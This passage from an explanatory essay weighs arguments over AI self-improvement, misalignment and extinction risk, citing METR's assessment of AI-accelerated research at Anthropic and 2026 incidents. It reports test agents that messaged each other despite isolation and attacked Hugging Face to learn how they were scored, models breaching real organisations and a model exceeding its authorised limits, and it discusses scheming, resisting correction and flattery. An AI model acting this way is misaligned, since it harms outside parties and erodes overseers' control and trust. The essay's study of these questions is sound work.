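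Narayanan and Kapoor also think that forecasters confuse intelligence with power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another such tool, so they compare advanced AI with people who use AI, and doubt that it would have much of an advantage outside a few fields like chess. They accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable, but not that this must make it more powerful, since people decide what it may do.

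Narayanan and Kapoor believe ordinary safeguards can keep that decision in human hands. Someone who has to approve every action soon starts approving them without checking, but companies can audit AI systems, monitor them for odd behaviour, give them only the access they need and install automatic cut-offs like the ones that halt trading when a stock market crashes. Companies also have a commercial reason to be careful. In self-driving cars, Waymo was cautious and leads the field, while Cruise and Uber's unit took more risks and failed. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that markets and regulators did worse with social media, where it is hard to trace harm to a product. They also leave out military AI, which is a large gap because a government that feels threatened might give an AI system real power before anyone has shown that it is reliable.

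### The reply: AI that improves AI

Kokotajlo and his colleagues replied a few months later in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They expected recursive self-improvement to begin within two to ten years and to produce AI so capable that arguments about what it can't do would no longer apply. They argued that slow adoption in places like hospitals and factories wouldn't prevent this, because the self-improvement would happen inside AI companies, which face little regulation and already use their own newest models. The other users who matter most in their scenario are the government and the military, and Narayanan and Kapoor set the military case aside.

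They also dispute that adoption is slow. They argue that its speed depends on the boldest users, and that the sepsis tool shows only how the most careful ones behave. They cite one survey in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. But these surveys count people who use AI at all and don't measure how much they rely on it, a weakness Narayanan and Kapoor had already found in the 40% figure. A doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan counts as a user, even though the chatbot has no control over the patient's care.

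The AI Futures Project argues more persuasively that AI's slow learning may not be permanent. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, some of them in 10 or 20 hours at the wheel. Self-driving cars took decades because today's AI needs far more data than a person does, but nobody has shown that future AI will need as much. A reader who had taught people to ride motorcycles objected that learners seem to reuse abilities evolution gave them for balance, which engineers can't simply copy. Kokotajlo and his colleagues also see no reason for progress to stop at the human level, since each generation's geniuses and champions surpass the last. The same reader pointed out that champions improve by smaller and smaller margins. He thought a better argument would be that AI depends on things with much higher limits than muscles or brains, such as the number of transistors that fit in a building.

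The AI Futures Project agrees that audits and monitoring are useful safeguards while AI is near the human level, but expects them to offer little protection against a superintelligence.

The dispute depends largely on whether AI will improve itself, and Narayanan's position on that has changed. In September 2025 he and Kapoor wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that their thesis would hold even if AI began to improve itself. In a July 2026 keynote, published in the newsletter as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan called the framework correct "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement. He still denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In an interview with Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, he again predicted that the transformation would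 take decades. But his July claim is narrower than the 2025 one, and someone who expects self-improvement soon could accept it.

### Are language models the wrong design?

LeCun has a more basic objection, that language models will never reach human-level intelligence. Alliancy, a French technology magazine, reported in September 2026 that he calls them "not a viable path" to it. One of his arguments is that errors accumulate as a model writes, one token (a small piece of text) at a time. If it has a chance *e* of going wrong at each token and can't recover, its chance of writing *n* tokens without an error is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an average of one error per thousand tokens, that chance is 37% for an answer of 1,000 tokens and less than 1% for 5,000.

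LeCun also argues that machines have to learn how the physical world works from something richer than text, such as video. In 2024 he told Fridman that a large language model learns from about 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text, which would take a person 170,000 years to read, while a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, some 50 times as much. He left Meta to build systems that learn from such richer data.

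The argument about errors has become less convincing. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person, and estimates the length at which each model succeeds half the time. This estimate, called the model's time horizon, rose from about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The tasks are mainly software work, and the longer ones take so many steps that a model that couldn't notice and fix its mistakes would hardly ever finish them.

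Reliability is still a problem. When METR tested Claude Opus 4.5, a slightly older model, its time horizon was 4 hours and 49 minutes at a 50% success rate but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. If the risk of failure were the same for every minute of a task, the 80% figure would be about an hour and a half, so the model failed at a surprising number of short tasks even though it could complete some very long ones. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's warning that reliability lags behind capability. Few businesses would let a system work unsupervised on tasks it gets wrong one time in five.

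Time horizons can't show whether progress sped up during 2026. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in the spring.

LeCun's argument about data is still unresolved, because tests of software work don't measure whether a machine understands the physical world. But it may matter less for the danger than it seems to, because most AI research consists of mathematics, code and experiments on computers. A system that couldn't load a dishwasher might still speed up that research and help invent the design that LeCun thinks is missing.

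### Does research get harder faster than AI gets better?

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, doubts that the loop would accelerate. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he examines the claim that self-improving AI would grow more intelligent at an increasing rate until it far surpassed people. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs strong evidence, and he finds little. Good ideas usually become harder to find. The chip industry, for example, now needs about 18 times as many researchers to double the density of transistors as it did in the early 1970s. Thorstad also expects limits on energy, hardware and money. More computing power often brings disappointing returns, too. In chess and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power has produced only steady improvement.

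Thorstad's evidence that ideas get harder to find is compatible with an explosion in AI capability, as long as they don't get harder too quickly. Suppose AI does all the research, its research speed doubles whenever its capability doubles, and the first doubling takes a year. If each doubling takes exactly twice as much work as the one before, the pace stays constant. If each takes 1.6 times as much work, the second doubling takes 9.6 months, the third takes 7.7, and an unlimited number would fit into five years, though in reality physical limits would intervene. If each takes 2.4 times as much work, the second doubling takes more than 14 months and the fifth takes about 25.

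Bottlenecks make an intelligence explosion less likely. If a tenth of the work must proceed at human speed, AI can't make the whole process more than ten times as fast, however quickly it does the rest. Experiments also need chips, and AI can't double the chip supply just by thinking faster.

Both sides expect AI's power to increase continuously, with no single moment of take-off. The AI Futures Project warns people who find that comforting that a continuous slope can still be dangerously steep, like the face of Mount Everest. But gradual progress does weaken one part of the case for near-certain doom. Kraus (2025) points out in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that Yudkowsky and Soares assume a clean break between systems that are weak enough to study safely and the first ones that could kill everyone. Without that break, developers might use each generation of AI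 to make the next one safer, provided they had enough time between generations.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

Most of the evidence on whether the loop has begun is inside the companies. Under Anthropic's safety policy, AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress if the company's models improve at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic had previously found no sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI. In early November 2026, however, it said in a filing for its stock-market launch that it "may imminently meet" the threshold (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

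METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared the same week. METR's team had spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were confident that the speedup didn't come from faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to make a model. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though they thought other causes mattered more in late 2025.

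The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their central estimate as a speed-up of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1, which is almost no speed-up, to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and that it falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The result also depends on unreleased models. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone who looked only at released models could reasonably see a single jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace.

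Outsiders can't check the most important part, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including its reasons for crediting AI. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions by saying the details would show other companies how to go faster. METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes, although they give it free use of their models. In May, METR (2026) also found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. These are reasons to trust METR's honesty, but readers still can't check its judgement about causes.

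Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. She also argues that doubling overall progress takes far more than doubling researchers' speed. A model's capability depends on both training compute and algorithms, so if compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve about two and a half to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In her simple model, labour and experiments matter equally, so tripling output without more computing power for experiments takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty, she gets a range of four to nine times, and raises it to roughly ten because ideas have been getting harder to find.

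Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Cotra finds the match with her own figure of ten striking, but it is weak confirmation. She acknowledges that the true number could be much higher or lower, and people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had slowed them down by 19%. Today's models are much better, so staff are probably right that they are faster now, but that doesn't mean they can tell a factor of 12 from a factor of 4.

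In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity distinguishes weak from strong recursion. In weak recursion, a technology helps people make better versions of it, as iron tools helped smiths make more iron, while in strong recursion it plans and builds its own successor. He sees ample evidence of weak recursion and almost none of strong, since people at Anthropic presumably still specify most of the tasks. He adds that METR ruled out training compute as the cause of the speed-up, but companies have also enormously expanded the computing power they use to run their models. If the speed-up depends on that expansion, it can continue only while investors pay for more chips, which is the kind of economic limit Thorstad had in mind.

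In September, Anthropic released a chart showing that, by its own measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research in August, up from under 1% in February. Narayanan expects people to remain the bottleneck even if that figure approaches 100%, because they'll do the hard-to-specify work between tasks. But he wants governments to regulate fully autonomous self-improvement, where he thinks humans could lose control.

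METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Thorstad's objection is therefore somewhat weaker, but one doubling of the pace can't refute it, because a useful new tool could double the speed of research once without speeding it up further. Cotra replies that even maintaining the new speed takes more and more help from AI, because researchers use up the easy ideas sooner. If the pace doubles again in the next year or two without a huge increase in spending on chips, it will be hard to argue that diminishing returns outweigh the help from AI.

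### How the sceptics' predictions have fared

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor judged that AI's effect on real-world software engineering was hard to measure but seemed modest. That description no longer fits the leading companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, but the true gain could be much smaller and still be large. People who expect AI to speed up its own development underestimated the effect too. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher cited by thezvi, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

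Two of the essay's predictions were specific enough to test. The first was that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. The Forecasting Research Institute has found that language models beat the median member of the public but still trail superforecasters, so this prediction has held so far. If recent gains continue, the models would catch up around mid-2027. The second prediction was that AI wouldn't be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025) found that GPT-4 usually out-argued human opponents in online debates when given a few personal facts about the person it was addressing. This is evidence against the view that people are near the limit of persuasion. But changing an opinion in a debate doesn't require anyone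 to act against their own interests, so this prediction remains untested.

The sceptics' claims about open-ended work have held up better. Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance*, from August 2026, lists two case studies under the title "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research". The agents did all the engineering on questions from unpublished papers, but the papers' authors rejected the results. François Chollet, an AI researcher quoted by Derek Thompson, says AI still can't do any job from 2022 from end to end, including translation and customer support. METR claims only to have seen AI speed up research under human direction, and neither the case studies nor Chollet's claim rules that out.

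### When might general AI arrive?

Forecasters who have followed this evidence still disagree by decades. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and expected it around 2050 if it does arrive by then. Superforecasters said 2047. Together, the experts' two answers imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by mid-century.

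In 2025 the AI Futures Project gave a range of two to ten years, or 2027 to 2035. In September 2026 the Brazilian magazine Exame reported on a paper in which more than 20 researchers said that some tentative extrapolations had AI completing months-long research projects by mid-2028. Cotra finds that what she calls a "naive" extrapolation of METR's result leads to superintelligence within a year, but this assumes that the acceleration compounds, which is the point in dispute.

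Part of the gap comes from timing. The panel answered in April and May 2026, before METR's assessment, and the institute thinks its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The definitions also differ. To meet the panel's standard, AI has to master every desk job, including those that rely on knowledge nobody has written down. Self-improvement requires it to be good only at AI research, where companies have plenty of data and can check many of the results quickly. A system could transform that field years before it could replace an experienced lawyer. Someone could therefore agree with the panel about 2050 and still worry about the next ten years.

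## Is misalignment as likely as the gloomiest forecasts assume?

If AI becomes far more capable than people, the danger depends on whether it pursues the aims its developers intended. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence built with today's methods would almost certainly be misaligned. Several of their best-informed critics also fear an AI takeover, but think the two have shown only that misalignment is possible.

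### From training to alien aims

The argument starts with how companies make AI. Engineers write a learning algorithm, not the rules by which a model answers a question. The algorithm, usually a form of gradient descent, calculates how a small change to each of the billions of numbers inside the model would affect its score on a task, shifts every number slightly in the direction that improves the score, and repeats. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore call AI "grown, not crafted", and the book's online *Resources for Chapter 2* contrasts it with software that people write by hand. Few critics dispute that engineers can read every number in a finished model but mostly can't explain why it gave a particular answer.

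Training also scores what a model does, whatever the reason. A model that answers politely gets the same score whether it does so because it has some concern for the user or because polite answers earn high marks. *The Problem*, an online statement of the case by Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, MIRI, compares this to training a tiger. Someone who trains a tiger not to eat him hasn't made it care whether he lives, and the training may fail if he forgets to feed it.

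Langosco and colleagues produced a small example in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They trained an AI agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran to the right-hand end and often ignored the coin. Its training scores couldn't have revealed the problem, because running right had always led to the coin.

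Yudkowsky and Soares use a comparison with evolution to argue that a superintelligence's aims would be badly wrong, not just slightly off. Our ancestors evolved substitutes for a wish to pass on their genes, such as a liking for sugar and fat, which helped because it led them to nourishing food. Once people invented junk food, calorie-free sweeteners and contraception, they could satisfy their desires without the results that had made those desires useful. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to leave AI with similar substitutes, like the tastes of their imaginary chatbot Mink. They call a mature AI's preferences "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained", in a passage quoted in *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

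An odd preference would do little harm in a system that only answered questions. But MIRI expects superintelligence to be persistent, because long projects, such as a research programme lasting years, require it. Stockfish, the leading chess program, changes its plans whenever an opponent blocks them but keeps trying to win. If a superintelligence were as persistent, people who tried to retrain it or switch it off would be obstacles to its goal.

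This view assumes that nobody can soon build a superintelligence that answers questions brilliantly but has no long-term goals. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in The Argument, says that the book barely defends this assumption and that most of the intelligent disagreement is about it, since many people picture the future as a much better ChatGPT. But the review also points out that companies are spending billions of dollars on agents that act independently, so even if a harmless question-answerer is possible, it may not be what they build.

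Yudkowsky and Soares also don't expect engineers to fix the aims later, because engineers normally learn by failing and trying again, and a misaligned system that can take over won't allow a second attempt. MIRI argues that rehearsals don't help much either. Giving someone power in a board game while they know you are watching won't show you whether they would abuse real power. Similarly, an AI system that would seize control if it could has a strong reason to behave well until it can.

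For these reasons, MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments step in soon and forcefully.

### Do developers get only one try?

In *More Was Possible*, a September 2025 review for the magazine Asterisk, Clara Collier objects, as Kraus does, that the argument depends on a sudden jump in capability. If AI improves without such a jump, even quickly, developers get more than one try. Several competing systems might also become more inclined to seek power over a period of years, which would give people many chances to notice. Collier complains that the book gives the jump two sentences in its introduction and never defends it. She also notes that Yudkowsky once expected AI to spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but that it has spent plenty of time there.

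After an earlier version of her essay appeared, Yudkowsky answered that his arguments don't depend on a fast jump. MIRI's board-game comparison gives him some support. Even if AI improves gradually, there is a first moment at which it could take over if it tried, and nobody can observe before then what it does when it has that option.

Collier's objection still makes a large difference to the odds. Suppose a single leap to superintelligence has a 90% chance of ending in disaster. If developers cover the same distance in ten smaller steps and learn enough along the way to cut the risk to 5% a step, the total risk is about 40%. These figures are invented, but someone who accepted similar odds could reject near-certainty and remain very worried, as Collier does. The lower total depends on developers learning between steps, and if AI research speeds up so much that all ten take only a few months,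 they may not learn enough to keep the risk at 5% a step.

In *Against Doom & Pause AI*, Gyges gives another reason to doubt a sudden jump. Early discussions of AI risk often imagined "a brain in a box in a basement" that improved itself until it outclassed human society. Today's AI needs too much electricity and too many chips to be trained in a basement, and Gyges thinks perhaps five companies are worth watching. He admits that this could change if someone finds far more efficient algorithms or computers. His argument is about where a jump might happen, and a jump inside one of those companies would be no less dangerous than one in a basement.

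Gyges also draws on the blog of Beren Millidge, an AI researcher who thinks that keeping a self-improving system aligned will take constant adjustment, however good its starting point. Engineers have a well-developed theory for such problems. An autopilot, for example, corrects small errors throughout a flight, and nobody expects to set the course perfectly before take-off. Constant adjustment works only while the system accepts correction. MIRI expects a capable system with the wrong aims to resist correction, because any change to its aims would make it less likely to achieve its current ones.

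If progress is gradual, an AI system with bad aims will probably act on them before it is strong enough to succeed, and the failed attempt might scare governments into shutting the technology down. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that such a warning would come from a much weaker system, so companies could treat it as a fault to fix and carry on. Neither outcome seems close to certain, which counts against estimates that put the chance of disaster above 90%.

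Collier's sharpest criticism is that the argument has changed so little. Yudkowsky reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he assumed that programmers would craft AI by hand, because he thought an AI's values would shift drastically as it improved itself. If that is the real reason, it doesn't matter whether AI is grown or crafted, and the book's chapter on the subject adds nothing. Collier thinks growing AI might even help, because models learn from human writing and so absorb human values and ways of thinking. When chatbots flatter users into dependence, the cause is the familiar profit motive, since flattery keeps people engaged. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, sent jealous, angry messages to a journalist in 2023, but developers have since made such overtly hostile behaviour very rare.

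Collier agrees that the methods used to fix Sydney may not work on far more capable systems, but she objects that the book treats Sydney as evidence of danger and leaves out the fix. Transformer's *Book Review* makes nearly the opposite complaint, that Yudkowsky and Soares use too little of the growing evidence that some of their fears have begun to come true. Both complaints are fair. Yudkowsky and Soares rely so heavily on parables and analogies that readers can't easily tell which observations their argument depends on.

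### Is training like evolution?

The analogy with evolution matters most, because it is the basis for claiming that an AI's aims will be far from what developers want. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, disputes the analogy in *My objections to “We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*. He argues that evolution couldn't reward our ancestors for caring about genetic fitness, because they had no concept of it, and so had to work through hunger and desire. Human values appear throughout a language model's training data, so developers can reward conduct that draws on a concept the model already has.

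Developers can also look ahead, which evolution couldn't. Evolution could not select against the use of contraception before contraception existed, but a company worried about a particular failure can create the situation in which it would occur and train against it. Langosco and colleagues largely fixed their coin problem by moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels. That is encouraging, but someone first had to notice that reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand wall were different goals.

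Soares replied to this line of thought in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, saying that it confuses knowing what people want with caring about it. He says nobody ever disputed that AI will be able to work out what people want. People understand genetic fitness very well but still use contraception, because understanding it didn't make them want it. He also denies that the good behaviour of today's models is reassuring. Squirrels don't use birth control, but that is no evidence about what they would do if they became intelligent enough to invent it.

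Pope answered in the comments that Soares had misread the argument, which was about the order in which a model learns things. He and his co-author Nora Belrose think human values are easy for a model to learn and to connect to its decisions, so it would become aligned before it became capable enough to destroy civilisation. Pope also thinks inferences from evolution to AI training are nearly worthless, because the two produce their results through different causes.

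Pope has the stronger argument about knowledge. People's drives didn't change when they learned about genetic fitness, but evolution had fixed those drives long before. Their case is therefore weak evidence about a model that has the concept while its habits are still forming. But Pope doesn't show that training will pick the right concept. The most important method for making chatbots behave rewards answers that people rate highly. When raters make mistakes, a model that aims for high ratings scores better than one that aims for the users' good. MIRI cites flattery as a result of this method, and expects the method to fail completely once AI proposes plans that people can't evaluate. Flattery is a mild fault, but it is the kind of substitute that Yudkowsky and Soares predict.

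Belrose and Pope's essay *AI is easy to control* makes the strongest claim on the hopeful side. In a passage Gyges quotes, they argue that even superhuman AI will remain "much more controllable than humans" for the foreseeable future, and that each controllable generation can help control the next. *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, a more pessimistic reply, reports that Belrose and Pope put the risk of extinction from AI at 1%. A parent or an employer can only reward and punish from outside, but a developer can calculate how every number in a model contributes to an unwanted answer and change all of them directly. Pope stresses that this works even if the developer doesn't know what the numbers mean.

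Soares took them to mean that researchers would come to understand the inside of a model. He replied that this research is slow, and that researchers will probably learn from it how to make AI more capable before they learn how to make it safe. That may be right, but it doesn't answer the point about direct adjustment. A better answer is that direct adjustment moves a model precisely towards whatever the developer measures, but can't correct a fault that the measurement misses. The argument therefore depends again on whether people can judge what a highly capable system is doing.

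Even a fairly hopeful view of training leaves a substantial risk. Suppose someone thinks ordinary training has a 70% chance of giving a superintelligence acceptable aims, and that researchers have a 70% chance of repairing the aims if it doesn't. The chance of misalignment is then 9%. The second figure may well be too high, because if ordinary training failed, the problem would be harder than this person expected.

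### Counting the possible aims

*Counting arguments in AI safety* describes a more abstract argument that often lies behind the evolution analogy. The argument is that a superintelligent AI could have any of a vast range of goals, and only a tiny share of them are compatible with our survival. Without a good reason to think training favours that share, we should expect the AI's goals to fall outside it. MIRI makes a similar point with the analogy of a lottery in which most tickets lose.

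Carlsmith used a version of this argument in a later report on scheming, in which an AI system pretends to share its developers' aims so that it can pursue its own later. An honest model needs fairly specific goals to score well in training, whereas a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, since almost any would give it a reason to score well. There are therefore "more" high-scoring schemers than high-scoring honest models, so training is more likely to produce a schemer, other things being equal.

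Belrose and Pope reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* with a parody about a neural network that learns to add pairs of four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible problems, and one experiment used only 992 of them for training. Each remaining problem has one right answer and 19,998 wrong ones, so the networks that get the 992 right and nearly everything else wrong vastly outnumber the networks that can add. By the counting argument, training should practically never produce a network that can add, but networks do learn to add.

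Bad networks are possible, but ordinary training somehow avoids them. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately produced networks that were nearly perfect on the training examples but did no better than chance on new ones. These often lay close to the networks that ordinary training finds, one of which scored 98.5% on new examples. Belrose and Pope conclude that we shouldn't treat every possible outcome as equally likely just because we don't know which will occur. A die almost never comes to rest on a corner, though there are many angles at which it could. Gyges compares the counting argument to the creationist claim that evolution could never find a working protein because so many proteins don't work.

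Carlsmith told them that he relies more on a looser version of the argument: there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer, so the possibility deserves real weight until someone explains why training would avoid it. Belrose and Pope think this fails for the same reason, because researchers could once have said the same about networks that memorise their training examples. Others have objected that researchers spent years finding ways to prevent memorisation, so their success doesn't show that scheming will be easy to prevent. The comparison is also incomplete because new addition problems closely resemble the old ones, whereas people worry that a superintelligence will face choices unlike any in its training. Belrose and Pope acknowledge that nobody yet knows which of a model's habits will dominate in unfamiliar situations.

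Belrose and Pope also question whether an AI system has a goal in the required sense. Imagine hospital software that generates many plans for an operation, estimates how likely each is to cause a lawsuit, and picks the safest. Because the estimate is based on past plans, they expect a more thorough search to find plans that exploit quirks in the estimate, such as an instruction to clean the operating theatre forever. They do not expect a more powerful version to blackmail the management into cancelling all surgery. On their view, what we call a system's goal, such as avoiding lawsuits, is a summary of its behaviour, and it is a mistake to imagine a hidden planner inside the system. The example is persuasive for software that scores written plans, but less so for an agent whose training rewards real results, because such an agent gets credit for any method that works.

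I think Belrose and Pope's criticism of counting arguments shows that the number of possible goals can't justify a 90% chance of disaster. *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* agrees, and says that only flimsy arguments support the idea of deceptive AI. But refuting these arguments doesn't show that the danger is small. Belrose and Pope's 1% estimate has to rest on their claim that developers can steer AI well, which remains unsettled for systems that people can't evaluate.

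### Would an imitator be safe?

Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter ask instead which kinds of AI are dangerous. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* considers systems trained only to imitate people. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few who did would let everyone die. An AI that did both would therefore be a terrible imitation of a person, and training strongly discourages terrible imitations. Cohen and Hutter also rebut six counterarguments. Most of these involve some part of the system taking over the whole for its own purposes, which they find implausible in each case.

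A commenter on the paper pointed out that no one has ever controlled all of humanity because no one has been able to, so we can infer little from this about what people would do with the opportunity. Plenty of people might seize power if they could, but few of them would want everyone dead, so the objection should raise our estimate of the risk of tyranny more than our estimate of the risk of extinction.

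A limit on capability makes the argument less useful. The alignment paper *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) grants that imitation has real safety benefits, but sees no reason to think an imitator would become more capable than the people it copies. It proposes asking a model to predict what people would produce under conditions that don't yet exist. This could yield better work than any the model has seen, but only work that some conceivable human could produce. A company that wants superintelligence would have to go beyond that limit.

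Cohen and Hutter say their reassurance doesn't extend to agents that plan over the long term and learn by reinforcement, which developers train to be as competent as possible rather than as human as possible. They think a sufficiently competent agent of this kind would probably cause human extinction under plausible conditions, and they want governments to restrict such agents. Companies first train today's leading models to predict human writing, then use reinforcement learning to make them better at tasks. Collier's hope that models inherit human values depends mainly on the first stage, and Christiano's fears depend mainly on the second. As companies put more effort into the second stage, imitating human writing does less to keep the models safe.

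### What the incidents of 2026 add

Until recently, both sides argued mostly from analogies and small experiments. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were being tested on their hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, 2026). They seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test would score them. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days after it ended. OpenAI did not establish that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

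At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, some as early as April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). In September, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits, according to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

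To a pessimist, the attack on Hugging Face looks like an example of the evolution analogy. OpenAI wanted to measure a skill, and its agents pursued the score instead. Nobody had asked them to attack another company, and the people in charge learned about it late. An optimist can point out that the agents' purpose was easy to understand and closely tied to the task, and that there was no sign of a plan to gain power over people. Anthropic's cases are weaker evidence about aims. If a tester tells a model to break into a practice target but leaves a route open to a real one, the model may only be following instructions in the wrong place. With GPT-6.1 Astra, the pessimist notes that one of the world's leading developers couldn't keep its new model within bounds, while the optimist notes that testing caught the fault and the company held the model back.

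The year's good news can also be read both ways. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in Claude Opus 5.5 as "low" and reported that AI systems carrying out alignment research had succeeded against ten alignment failures. The rating does little to settle the argument, because Hubinger, who thinks there is more than a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone, also thinks the risk from present models is low. The rating is also Anthropic's judgement of its own product, and METR had found one of the company's earlier risk ratings poorly supported.

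The automated researchers are more interesting because Belrose and Pope predicted that each generation of AI would help control the next. MIRI considers it unsound to use AI that may be misaligned to align more powerful AI. The automated researchers' success in tackling ten failures suggests that AI can do useful repair work, but it doesn't show that AI can find a failure nobody has noticed, or that people could tell whether an AI researcher was hiding one.

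Both camps can claim confirmation because both expected a year much like this one. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to misbehave in odd ways while it is weak and to behave well when that serves its goals. People who see alignment as ordinary engineering expect faults, followed by repairs. How much an event should change someone's belief in a claim depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the event's probability if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose an attack like the one in July had a 90% chance of happening if alignment is very hard and a 60% chance if it is manageable. The ratio is 1.5, and someone who thought there was a 10% chance that alignment is very hard should raise that to about 14%. These numbers are illustrative too, but it is hard to choose plausible ones that would turn an optimist into a pessimist.

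The incidents are a bigger problem for the most confident optimists. Belrose and Pope thought it unlikely that their hospital software would attack the computer it ran on to improve its scores. OpenAI's agents were a different kind of system, but they did break into another company's computers, apparently to learn about their scoring. Pope's claim about the order of learning also looks weaker, because GPT-6.1 Astra was highly capable and still went beyond its authority. But it was far from being able to destroy civilisation, so Pope could reasonably say there is time for the values to catch up.

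Critics complain that no evidence would count against the pessimists' view. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this charge in the title of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, but they have a stake in the answer because they wrote for a company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. Gyges argues that the pessimists should have changed their minds when language models turned out to be good at understanding what people mean. Soares can answer that he always expected AI to understand us. His comparison with squirrels is harder to defend, because it treats good behaviour by today's models as almost no evidence against his view.

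His other argument can be tested. He says that humanity's first scientific theories usually fail when conditions change, as Newton's mechanics did at very high energies. Researchers could try to predict how each new generation of AI will behave when it seems to have a real chance to escape control. If their predictions held through several large gains in capability, he would have much less reason to expect the next one to fail. One correct prediction would prove little, and the last step to superintelligence would remain untested, but a long run of correct predictions would be hard to reconcile with odds above 90%.

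Optimists would have reason to worry if models broke their limits more often as they became more capable, even though developers trained harder against it. A clear case of scheming, in which a model behaves well under supervision so that it can gain power later, would be worse. Anthropic's researchers have produced models that keep secrets from their evaluators, but they trained the models to do so, which shows that a model can deceive, not that ordinary training teaches it to. If ordinary training produced a scheming model, Belrose and Pope could hardly keep their estimate at 1%.

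## Could AI kill everyone?

Even if AI becomes far more capable than people and doesn't share our aims, a forecast of extinction comes true only if AI kills everyone on Earth, including submarine crews and people on remote islands. Collier notes that safety advocates widely agree a superintelligence could dominate the world but disagree more about whether everyone would die.

### The missing explanation

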